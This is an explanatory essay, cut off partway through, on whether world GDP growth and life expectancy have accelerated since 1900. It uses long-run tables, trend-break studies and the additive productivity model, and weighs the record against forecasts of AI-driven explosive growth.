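# Whether World GDP Growth and Life Expectancy Are Accelerating, and What the Long-Run Record Implies for Forecasts of Transformative AI

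## What do GDP and life expectancy measure, and what would count as acceleration?

Gross domestic product (GDP), which measures how much people produce, and life expectancy, which measures how long they live, are two of the broadest measures of human progress. Both rose enormously over the past century, but neither shows a lasting acceleration. World output has grown by roughly 2 to 5 percent a year in every long period since the late nineteenth century, and life expectancy has climbed at a steady or slowing pace. Some people close to the AI industry expect much faster economic growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas 2026) collects several of their forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. In his essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner considers growth of 30 percent or more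 possible in the coming decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, both economists, consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. But growth sped up a great deal over the past ten thousand years, so history does not settle the matter in their favour.

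### Output

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The flour a bakery uses is not counted separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. Real GDP removes inflation by valuing each year's output at the prices of one fixed year, so a rise means more or better goods and services rather than higher prices. GDP excludes unpaid housework and most of the benefit people get from free services.

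Adding up countries' output requires a common currency, but market exchange rates understate output where prices are low. Suppose a haircut costs 20 dollars in Chicago and the equivalent of 4 dollars in Lucknow. At market rates, the Indian haircut adds a fifth as much to world output as the American one, though the customer gets the same service. Purchasing-power adjustment corrects for this. Surveyors price a comparable basket of goods in each country, and economists convert currencies at the rates that make the basket cost the same everywhere. Our World in Data explains that statisticians first express a country's output in the local prices of a benchmark year, then apply that year's purchasing-power rates. The result is in international dollars, each of which buys in any country about what a US dollar bought in the United States in the benchmark year. Gross world product (GWP), or world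 GDP, is the sum of all countries' output, adjusted for inflation.

The conversion method affects the growth rate of world GDP as well as its level, because it determines each country's weight. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected advanced economies to grow by 2.1 percent that year and emerging and developing economies by 3.7 percent, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If emerging and developing economies have 60 percent of the weight, roughly their share after purchasing-power adjustment, the world grows by 3.1 percent. If they have 40 percent, which is closer to their share at market exchange rates, it grows by 2.7 percent. The IMF's own April forecast for 2026 had a similar gap, with world growth of 3.1 percent, or 2.6 percent at market rates, as the brokerage JM Financial Services reported. The October edition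 of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) again gives the baseline both ways. Method alone can therefore change world growth by half a percentage point, which may explain why two sources disagree about whether growth was faster in one decade than in another.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, notes that many economists split world GDP growth into three components: population growth, growth in GDP per person at the frontier, and catch-up growth. The frontier is the country or group of countries with the highest technology and income, usually the United States. Catch-up growth comes from copying richer economies, which a frontier economy cannot do. India's 7.7 percent growth in 2025 owes much to methods developed earlier in other countries. Population growth is the easiest component to remove.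 INED's *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute draws from United Nations figures, puts world population growth at 8.3 people per 1,000 a year, or about 0.8 percent. Subtracting that from the 3.1 percent GDP growth forecast for 2026 leaves about 2.3 percent growth in world output per person.

World GDP growth can accelerate even when no single country grows faster than before, if fast-growing countries come to make up more of the world economy. Faster growth in frontier GDP per person would be stronger evidence of acceleration, but Davidson found that it has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up and some recent signs of a slowdown.

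Most modern GDP figures come from three sources. The World Bank publishes national accounts for recent decades, and the IMF adds forecasts twice a year. For earlier periods, nearly everyone relies on the work that the economist Angus Maddison began and *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2023) continues, with data for 169 countries up to 2022. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2024) combines World Bank and Maddison figures into one series from the year 1 to 2022, in international dollars at 2017 prices. Its earliest points are reconstructions, not measurements. Estimates for even the better-documented centuries depend on the choice of benchmark year. *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares a 1990 benchmark, a 2011 benchmark and a method that combines several, and analyses the biases of each.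 The choice most affects estimates of how rich countries were relative to each other in the distant past, and therefore how much each contributes to the world total.

### Length of life

Period life expectancy is how long a newborn would live on average if this year's death rates at every age lasted for life. Saloni Dattani's *Period versus cohort measures* (Our World in Data, 2023) illustrates the calculation with 1,000 imaginary infants. If 5 in 1,000 infants died in the year being measured, 995 of the imaginary infants reach age one. Demographers then apply the same year's death rate for one-year-olds to those 995, its rate for two-year-olds to the survivors, and so on until none are left. The average number of years lived is the period life expectancy, which summarises one year's death rates and does not predict how long anyone will live.

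Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in a given year. When death rates fall over time, it is higher than period life expectancy. In France in 1930, period life expectancy was 57 years, but children born that year lived 69 years on average, according to Our World in Data's *On average, people have lived much longer than the period life expectancy*. The period figure is calculated as if a baby born in 1930 would face 1930's death rates for 60-year-olds on turning 60. Those babies turned 60 in 1990, after penicillin and six decades of other improvements had lowered death rates.

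The ONS, Britain's official statistics office, notes in *Period and cohort life expectancy explained* (2023) that period and cohort life expectancy would match only if death rates at each age never changed. It puts the gap at 8 to 10 years for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000. The demographers Goldstein and Wachter describe the same gap as a lag, with current period life expectancy in the industrialised world matching that of cohorts born 40 to 50 years ago. This is roughly consistent with the British gap, since if period life expectancy rises by two years a decade, a 45-year lag makes a difference of nine years.

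Cohort figures address the more natural question, but they take much longer to become available. The Human Mortality Database, a research collection of death and population counts for countries with good records, publishes an estimate for a cohort only once 99 percent of the relevant data are in. Estimates for more recent cohorts are partly forecasts. INED's *Declining improvement in life expectancy over the generations* reports that, assuming a maximum age of 105, a forecast made in 2025 had to cover 20 years for people born in 1940 and 80 years for those born in 2000. Any speed-up or slowdown among young cohorts therefore depends largely on forecasts. Period figures require no forecast, and most long-run comparisons use them.

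Annual life expectancy figures have the weakness that they jump with every epidemic and war. The main worldwide source is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, whose 2024 edition gives estimates for every country and year from 1950 to 2023 and projections after that. The United Nations puts world life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2024, up from 70.9 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Measured from that low, the recovery would look like a sharp acceleration. *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (Global Issues, 2026) reports separate World Health Organization estimates of 73.4 years in 2019 and 73.3 in 2023, so by those estimates life expectancy had only nearly returned to its earlier level after four years.

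### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount each year, exponentially when it gains the same percentage, and super-exponentially when that percentage rises as the quantity gets larger. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cover all three cases by writing economic growth as dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where Y is output, dY/dt is the speed at which it increases, and c sets how strongly that speed depends on current output. Growth is linear when c is 0, exponential when c is 1, and hyperbolic when c is above 1. Hyperbolic growth is a super-exponential form that reaches infinity at a finite date.

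The table shows three quantities that each start at 100 and gain 30 in the first decade. Brackets show the percentage gain over the preceding ten years.

| Year | Linear (c = 0) | Exponential (c = 1) | Super-exponential (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 130 (30%) | 130 (30%) | 130 (30%) |
| 20 | 160 (23%) | 169 (30%) | 186 (43%) |
| 30 | 190 (19%) | 220 (30%) | 325 (75%) |
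| 40 | 220 (16%) | 286 (30%) | 1,300 (300%) |

After ten years the three quantities are indistinguishable, and after twenty the differences are still small enough to be missed in poor data. By year 40 the super-exponential quantity is growing at 30 percent a year, and shortly after year 43 the formula gives infinity. No real economy can do that, so a hyperbolic curve that fits the past must eventually fail, and the useful question is how far growth climbs before then. Growth can also be super-exponential without heading for infinity on a particular date, as in an economy whose growth rate rises slowly from 2 to 3 to 4 percent over two centuries.

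For exponential growth the clearest summary is the doubling time. A quantity that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

At 3 percent this is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30 percent it is 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
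| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2.0 |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

Moll and Imas recommend starting from the right-hand column, by first asking how much richer the world will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate, because growth rates sound smaller than they are. In their example, being twice as rich in 15 years, which most people would call a lot, takes growth of just 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold rise in the same time takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that pace makes it a hundredfold. Anyone who forecasts such a rate is also forecasting a rise of that size. Moll and Imas say plainly that standard growth theory permits such rates.

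### Two tests of acceleration

Steady growth means a constant percentage rate for GDP, but a constant number of years gained per decade for life expectancy. If life expectancy rises by 2.5 years every decade, the gain is 5 percent per decade starting from 50 but 3.3 percent starting from 75, so measuring it in percentages makes a regular improvement look like a slowdown. GDP should not be measured in absolute amounts, because any economy with constant exponential growth would then always appear to be accelerating. An economy of 100 that grows by 3 percent a year adds 3 in its first year and 6 a year once it has doubled.

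For GDP, acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate, while for life expectancy it means a rising number of years gained per calendar year. The definitions differ because output compounds. Part of this year's production goes into machines and research that raise next year's, so a constant percentage growth rate is the natural baseline for "no change". Years of life don't compound in that way.

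An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. Halving the death rate at every adult age therefore gives a 68-year-old the risk that a 60-year-old used to face, and adds about eight years of life. Halving it again adds roughly another eight. Because each equal percentage fall in death rates adds a roughly equal number of years, life expectancy can rise in a straight line while medicine improves exponentially. Even extraordinary medical progress could not multiply life expectancy as output has multiplied, unless ageing itself slowed.

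Both tests should use averages over decades, or at least measurements from one peak to the next, rather than single years. Recessions and pandemics depress both series, and the rebounds inflate them. The rise must also last, and for world GDP growth it should exceed the roughly half a percentage point that a change of weights alone can produce.

### Explosive growth and transformative AI

Much of the AI debate concerns a far larger change than acceleration in this sense. Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu require GWP in the year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes mere recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and the next year restored it to 100, growth that year would be 43 percent, but output would be well below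 the required 130. They also specify output as it would be measured by statistical agencies at least as good as those in today's rich countries, which excludes benefits that never enter the accounts.

The threshold is demanding because it applies to the whole world. A country with a quarter of world output could grow by 30 percent and add only 7.5 points to the world rate. The threshold is also a round number, and no theory supports the exact figure. Growth of 10 percent in the United States would be a startling break with the past 150 years but would still fall far below the threshold, so evidence against explosive growth is not necessarily evidence against a large acceleration. Moll and Imas offer a bet with a threshold of 15 percent growth in US output per person, which tests a different claim from Davidson's.

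Transformative AI is a looser term, used here to mean AI that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some writers include a growth rate in the definition. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the term for AI that drives GWP growth to around 20 to 30 percent a year, which makes transformative AI and explosive growth nearly the same thing. Under the broader definition, AI can be transformative without causing explosive growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent. GDP growth reaches 15 percent, half the explosive threshold.

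A transformation might also come without a preceding boom. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, as saying that "growth stays at 5%/year" until the moment it happens. This scenario is consistent, whether or not one expects it, and in it the largest change in human history would not appear in growth statistics beforehand.

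## Has world economic growth sped up since 1900?

World economic growth rose sharply in the middle of the twentieth century and then partly fell back. It is now about one percentage point above its rate before the First World War, but well below its rate in the 1950s and 1960s. Almost any answer therefore depends on the starting year.

### Growth by period

The first four rows of the table come from Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). The last row combines World Bank estimates of world output, adjusted for purchasing power, with United Nations population figures. All numbers are average yearly growth in percent.

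| Period | World GDP | Population | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2000–2025 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The early figures are uncertain. Before the Second World War only ten countries had official estimates of national income, and scholars reconstructed the rest decades later. But the effect of an error in the starting level is spread over many years of growth. If world output in 1870 was 20 percent below Maddison's figure, growth up to 1913 was 2.6 percent a year instead of 2.1. That would remove about half of the gap between the pre-1914 rate and the rate after 1973, but only slightly reduce the lead of the 1950s and 1960s.

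The 2023 release of the Maddison data allows a rough check on the total. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) puts the rise in world GDP per person from 1820 to 2020 at 1,271 percent, or 13.7 times its 1820 level. Maddison's older figures put it at 9.1 times that level by 2001. The two sets of figures agree if output per person grew by 2.2 percent a year between 2001 and 2020, which is also the rate in the last row of the table. Errors in individual periods could still cancel out over the two centuries.

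Some of the revisions affect single periods. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, the compilers adopted new estimates of Chinese growth since the 1950s that are generally lower than the official ones. They also added a constant correction to each country's growth between 1990 and 2011 to reconcile two sets of international price comparisons. Neither revision is likely to change the table's order. China had less than 5 percent of world output in both 1950 and 1973, so cutting its growth by one percentage point lowers the world rate between those years by about 0.05 points.

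The weighting of countries matters more for the most recent period. In April 2026 the IMF put average world growth for 2000–19, just before the pandemic, at 3.7 percent. The website Human Progress gives 2.8 percent since 2000, which is typical of series that use market exchange rates. Growth in this century has been slightly faster or slightly slower than the 3.1 percent for 1973–2001, depending on the series. In the World Bank series, growth averaged roughly 3.5 percent a year up to 2015, then slowed to 3.1 percent in the following decade.

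### Two windows, two answers

Whether world economic growth has sped up depends on which periods are compared. World output grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1870 to 1950 and by 3.9 percent a year from 1950 to 2001, so the growth rate nearly doubled. But the rate fell by a third within the postwar period, from 4.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 to about 3.2 percent since.

Economists have disagreed about whether growth in the United States has sped up. In *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Ben-David and Papell (1994) recount that Paul Romer took 40-year averages of US growth between 1840 and 1978 and found rising rates. Moses Abramovitz used moving averages and found that US growth slowed between 1870 and 1953.

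One way to reduce the problem is to treat 1913 to 1973 as a single period, on the view that the postwar boom partly made up for output lost to two wars and a depression. World GDP grew by 3.0 percent a year over those sixty years, so the sequence of growth rates becomes 2.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 percent. On this reading, growth rose by about one percentage point after 1913, more than a change of weights can explain, and has changed little since.

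That increase is small compared with what super-exponential growth would require. In the formula dY/dt ∝ Y^c, the percentage growth rate is proportional to Y^(c−1), so if c = 2, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Typical output in 1973–2001 was about 14 times its level in 1870–1913, but the growth rate was only 1.4 times as high. That implies c of about 1.14, close to the exponential case of c = 1. The estimate is crude because it compares only two periods, and starting from 1950 would put c below 1, but no reasonable choice of dates since 1870 brings c near 2.

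### Population, the frontier and catch-up

The world economy grew faster in the late twentieth century than in the years before 1914, mainly because population grew faster. From 1870–1913 to 1973–2001, population growth rose by 0.8 percentage points, while growth in output per person rose by only 0.1.

The next table splits growth per person further into growth at the frontier, represented by the United States, and movement relative to it. "Gain on US" is growth in world GDP per person minus growth in US GDP per person, so it is negative when the world average grows more slowly. The US figure for 2000–2025 comes from American national accounts and population estimates. Rounding can make a row's sum differ from its total by 0.1.

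| Period | Population | US GDP per person | Gain on US | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 1973–2001 | 1.6 | 1.9 | −0.5 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2025 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Three things raised world economic growth from 1950 to 1973. World population growth was at its highest in the table, the United States grew unusually fast, and several large economies were catching up with it. In Maddison's figures, output per person rose from 48 to 68 percent of the American level in Western Europe and from 20 to 69 percent in Japan. The catching up then nearly stopped, and by 2001 Western Europe stood at 69 percent and Japan at 74. After 1973, growth in output per person fell from 8.1 to 2.1 percent a year in Japan and from 4.1 to 1.9 percent in Western Europe.

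China and India came to account for more of the world's growth. freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026), which charts the 2023 Maddison data, dates the start of sustained Chinese growth to the economic reforms of the 1970s. Indian growth began soon after independence in 1947 and sped up in the 1980s and again in the 2000s. The two countries' combined share of world output rose from 8 percent in 1973 to 18 percent in 2001, so their high growth rates also had a larger effect on the world rate.

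World output grew by 4.9 percent a year in 1950–73 and by 3.1 percent in 1973–2001. Without China and India, growth fell more sharply, from 5.0 to 2.6 percent. The two countries supplied 7 percent of the increase in world output in the earlier period and 25 percent in the later one.

Even so, average world output per person fell relative to that of the United States between 1973 and 2001. Output per person shrank by 1 percent a year in the former Soviet Union, and grew by only 0.9 percent in Latin America and 0.2 percent in Africa. Africa's population grew by 2.7 percent a year. Rapid population growth in poor countries lowers the world average even if no country becomes poorer, so "gain on US" understates how much individual countries caught up.

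After 2000, population growth slowed by about 0.5 percentage points and American growth per person slowed by a similar amount, but world growth held up because the average country gained on the United States faster than in any earlier period in the table. ABC News reported IMF figures showing 2025 growth of 5 percent in China and 7.7 percent in India. If China produces about a fifth of world output at purchasing-power rates and India about a twelfth, they contributed roughly 1.6 of that year's 3.5 percentage points of world growth.

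World growth has thus been steady partly by coincidence, because large changes in its parts have offset each other, and they may not continue to do so. With population now growing by 0.8 percent a year, world growth of 3.4 percent requires output per person to grow by about 2.6 percent, a rate that the world has sustained only in 1950–73. Catch-up can provide this as long as large countries remain far behind the leading economies and keep adopting their methods. Western Europe and Japan had largely stopped gaining on the United States by the time their output per person reached about 70 percent of the American level.

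### The American 2 percent

Growth at the frontier is the most direct evidence of whether new technology speeds up growth. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reproduces a chart by economist Charles Jones in which US income per person since 1870 stays close to a line rising by 2 percent a year. Income falls below the line in the Great Depression and rebounds during and after the Second World War. Jones lists inventions from those 150 years, including electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and concludes that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

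By Maddison's figures, income grew an average of 1.9 percent a year from 1870 to 2001. The rate ranged from 1.6 percent in 1913–50 to 2.5 percent in 1950–73, and since 2000 it has been about 1.3 percent. Two percent is therefore close to the average over a century and a half, but it is a poor estimate of growth in any particular generation. Income takes 54 years to double at 1.3 percent, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

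Using the United States also makes growth at the frontier look steadier than it was. In 1870 Britain was still richer per person. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, describe how the United States caught up and moved ahead by 1913. In the revised Maddison data, it overtook Britain in about 1880. Some early American growth was therefore catch-up growth, while Britain's output per person grew by only 1.0 percent a year between 1870 and 1913.

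Growth in the leading country rose more than growth in the United States alone. A series that begins with Britain and switches to the United States shows growth rising from about 1 percent before 1913 to nearly 2 percent for most of the twentieth century. Romer used the same approach over a longer period and found that growth in the leading countries had risen since 1700. The flat American line is strong evidence against acceleration after about 1900, but it partly obscures a rise in the decades before that. Growth theorists have several explanations for why the rate then stayed so even.

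### Tests for breaks in the trend

Choosing periods by eye can lead to the problem of the two windows, so economists have tried to choose the dates with a statistical procedure. Ben-David and Papell applied one to 16 countries that are now rich, using annual data that mostly begin in 1860 or 1870 and end in 1989. They wanted to know whether output returns to a steady trend after a shock or whether each shock shifts it permanently, a property statisticians call a unit root. A series with a unit root has no fixed trend line, so comparing its "steady" growth before and after a given date means little.

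For each possible break year, the procedure fits a trend whose level and slope may both change at that point, then measures how strongly output tends to return to that trend. The year with the strongest evidence of this tendency becomes the estimated break. Ben-David and Papell applied this procedure to 32 series of total and per-person output. At the 10 percent significance level, they could reject the unit root in only 2 series without a break, but in 20 when they allowed one.

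Nearly all the breaks coincide with catastrophes. The breaks for Japan and most of continental Europe fall around the Second World War, and those for Britain, Finland and Sweden around the First. Australia, Canada and the United States have breaks between 1925 and 1929. Growth was usually faster after the break, and across all 16 countries the steady rate of growth per person averaged nearly two and a half times the earlier rate.

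Some of this was recovery from destruction, as standard growth theory predicts, so Ben-David and Papell extended each country's old trend and looked only at the years after output had returned to it. France had reached that point by 1949, and Austria and Belgium by 1950. Growth per person in these later years still exceeded the old trend rate by 131 percent on average, so the postwar boom in the first table was much more than recovery.

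The United States and Canada were exceptions, showing little or no lasting acceleration. After the United States regained its old trend around 1940, its GDP per person grew by 1.9 percent a year, against 1.7 percent on the extrapolated trend. Canada's grew by 2.3 percent, against 2.4. Of the countries in the sample, these two had the least to gain from copying others for most of the period.

Ben-David and Papell explain the other countries differently. They find that the size of the initial collapse statistically accounts for about half of the variation in how much growth later rose. They connect this with Mancur Olson's theory that upheavals break up interest groups that had blocked more efficient uses of labour and capital. Catching up with the United States seems at least as important. A country that has regained its own prewar path can still be far behind the United States, which in 1950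 produced more than twice as much per person as Western Europe.

The method also has limits. It allows only one break, so for a country like France it combines the boom before 1973 and the slowdown afterwards into a single postwar growth rate. It allows that break only under the hypothesis of a steady trend, not under the rival hypothesis, which can bias the comparison. All 16 countries were rich by 1989, and choosing rich countries favours those whose growth had sped up.

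Ben-David and Papell also tested whether growth rates drift permanently upwards or downwards, and rejected this for all 16 countries at the 1 percent level. Their evidence fits occasional jumps to a new growth rate better than a rate that climbs year after year.

### Constant percentages or constant amounts?

A more radical challenge to the steady-growth picture concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Economists usually assume that TFP rises by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by a constant amount. With A for the level of TFP, the two models are

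exponential: A(t+1) = A(t) × (1 + g)

additive: A(t+1) = A(t) + b.

In postwar American data, b is about 0.025 when TFP is set to 1 in 1947. The models start with the same growth rate and then diverge.

| Year | Additive level | Additive growth rate | Exponential level at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.7 |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 4.4 |

Actual TFP growth had fallen to around 1 percent by the end of this span, as the additive model implies. If that model is right, what many economists call a productivity slowdown occurs because the same yearly addition is a smaller share of a larger total. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, Philippon claims that the additive model outperforms the exponential one in every country with TFP data, whether the country is rich or catching up.

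In Philippon's model, living standards can still rise by growing amounts, because higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to accumulate more capital. If capital receives a third of income and keeps pace with output, output per worker is proportional to TFP^1.5, so doubling TFP multiplies output per worker by 2.8. The percentage growth rate still keeps falling toward zero.

The postwar American record fits this surprisingly well. Inserting b = 0.025 into that relationship gives growth in output per worker of 2.8 percent a year for 1950–73, 1.9 percent for 1973–2001 and 1.4 percent for 2000–25. Actual growth per person was 2.5, 1.9 and 1.3 percent. The comparison ignores changes in education, hours and the share of people in work, and any model with a gradual slowdown would fit about as well. But it suggests that growth may have slowed since the war, even though the long-run trend looks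 like a steady 2 percent.

The main difficulty for the additive model is the longer record, since constant additions since the seventeenth century would imply extremely fast percentage growth at the beginning, which nobody observes. Philippon therefore allows the size of the yearly addition to change in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a reply by a writer on the history of technology, emphasises that the model is therefore only piecewise linear over long periods. A series of straight segments, each steeper than the last, can trace an accelerating curve, and the additive formula does not predict when the next segment will begin.

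A second objection is that 80 years of noisy data may not be enough to distinguish a straight line from a slow exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) respond in *Is Growth Additive?* with a Bayesian comparison that starts by giving the additive model a low probability, and they find that the American data still favour it. They also find that professional forecasts and productivity series from other countries are consistent with the additive model and inconsistent with the exponential one.

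The additive model describes growth since the war better than the exponential model does, at least for TFP. It suggests that continued 2 percent growth at the frontier is a somewhat optimistic default forecast. It is much less informative about a technology large enough to change the amount added to TFP each year, since Philippon's account includes three such changes.

### The latest figures and official projections

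World growth in 2026 remains within the historical range. In its October outlook, the IMF put growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, up from 3.0 percent in its July forecast, ABC News reported. The IMF expects 3.4 percent in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026).

The dip and recovery are largely due to the war in the Middle East. The IMF expects oil to cost nearly 41 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to contract before growing by 6.3 percent in 2027. Spending on AI is offsetting some of the damage, though how much of this investment shows up in measured growth is a separate question. Growth has also become more concentrated, with 32 countries accounting for 95 percent of it, compared with 54 in the April outlook.

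The World Bank's headline figures are lower because it weights countries at market exchange rates. Ahotor Online's *Global growth to ease to 2.6% in 2026 as challenges persist* reports the Bank's projections of 2.6 percent for 2026 and 2.7 percent for 2027. The Bank says the 2020s are on course to be the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s. NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* reports that the Bank also calls the recovery from the pandemic the strongest from any recession in six decades, because output per person in 2025 was 10 percent above its level just before COVID-19. These claims are consistent because 10 percent over six years is 1.6 percent a year, which is good for a period that includes a deep recession but unremarkable for a decade.

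Official forecasters expect medium-term growth to stay near its recent pace. In April the IMF projected a little over 3 percent, below the 3.7 percent average of 2000–19, and Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* (2026) describes the IMF's projections as flattening out through 2031. These forecasts change with each release, sometimes substantially. They also assume that temporary shocks fade and that growth then settles near its recent trend. The October baseline assumes that shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March 2027 and that the boom in AI demand moderates, so it excludes a sharp break in growth caused by AI.

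## Has life expectancy risen faster over time?

World life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, but it rose fastest decades ago. It increased by about five years per decade between 1950 and 1970, and by just under three in the decade before the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The world average

| Period | Start (years) | End (years) | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 2.9 |
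| 1950–1970 | 46.4 | 56.3 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 4.2 |
| 1980–1990 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2000 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 2.4 |
| 2000–2010 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
| 2010–2019 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 2.8 |
| 2019–2024 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 1.4 |

The figure for 1900 comes from Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, which relies on James Riley's estimates for world regions before 1950. The later figures are the UN's, as listed by the statistics website GeoRank. Few countries kept complete death records in 1900, so the figure for that year is rough. If life expectancy was really 35 in 1900, the gain up to 1950 was 2.3 years per decade instead of 2.9.

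The second row covers twenty years because China's Great Famine lowered world life expectancy from 51.6 years in 1958 to 47.8 in 1960. A row starting in 1960 would show a gain of 8.5 years in one decade, most of it recovery from the famine. The World Bank's series, which FRED reproduces as *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for the World*, gives a 1960 figure three years higher than the UN's, but the two nearly agree by 2024. In the World Bank's series, the gains per decade from 1970 onwards are 4.2, 3.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 2.4 years, so the slowdown appears in both sources.

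The faster gains after 2000 were partly a rebound. Life expectancy in Europe fell for several years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and AIDS limited Africa's gain to 2.4 years in the 1990s. Africa gained 5.2 years in the following decade.

Cardona and Bishai (2018), in *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950*, tested whether average gains had slowed simply because more countries had reached levels where further progress is hard. They sorted 139 countries into four groups by life expectancy at the start of each decade and found that gains shrank over time in all four. Among countries starting at 71 or above, gains fell from 4.8 years in the 1950s to 2.4 in the 2000s. A country at a given level in 2000 typically gained fewer years over the next decade than a country at the same level in 1950, even though better medicine was available. Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015), in *Are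 Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*, also found a slowdown across 166 countries, from 5.9 months per calendar year to 4.0 between 1950 and 2010.

COVID-19 then cut world life expectancy by 1.7 years over two years, returning it to its 2012 level. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about three times the number that countries reported as COVID-19 deaths. The UN estimates that life expectancy had regained its 2019 level by 2022. In WHO's series, it fell to a low of 71.5 years in 2021 and had not quite recovered by 2023, according to The New Indian Express' *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026). Healthy life expectancy, the years people live in good health, was still 0.4 years below its 2019 level in 2023.

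World life expectancy has regained its 2019 level but remains below its earlier trend. Had the pace of 2010–19 continued, the UN figure for 2024 would have been 74.0 years instead of 73.3. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects 77.4 years in 2054. That is a gain of 1.4 years per decade, about half the pace since 1995 and too slow to close the gap.

### From saving children to saving the old

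Much of the slowdown comes from a shift in the deaths that medicine and public health prevent, from those of infants to those of older people. Preventing an infant's death adds decades to one life, while preventing a death at 80 adds eight or nine years on average. Suppose 20 in 100 infants die and survivors live another 60 years. Halving infant mortality then saves 10 in 100 infants and adds six years to life expectancy. Where only 2 in 1,000 infants die, halving the rate saves 1 in 1,000 and adds about a month.

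How much life expectancy could still rise by preventing deaths among the young varies widely between countries. In the UN projections for 2026 listed by GeoRank, life expectancy at birth in Nigeria is 55.0 years, but people who reach 30 live to 67.2 on average. Preventing every death before 30 would therefore add about 12 years to life expectancy in Nigeria, compared with half a year in Japan.

Rising survival among adults has also increased life expectancy. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that most of the gains in the longest-lived countries before 1950 came from falling death rates at younger ages, and that improved survival past 65 drove the rise afterward. A Japanese woman aged 65 could expect to live 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more by about 2000. Her chance of reaching 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

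Like world GDP growth, average world life expectancy combines two processes. Poorer countries are catching up by preventing deaths that richer ones learned to prevent long ago, while the leading countries can gain only by lowering death rates among older people. Global Issues reports that noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia caused 74 percent of deaths worldwide in 2023, up from 58 percent in 2000. Catch-up may continue for decades, but the leading countries are a better guide to whether medicine itself is advancing faster.

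### The record line

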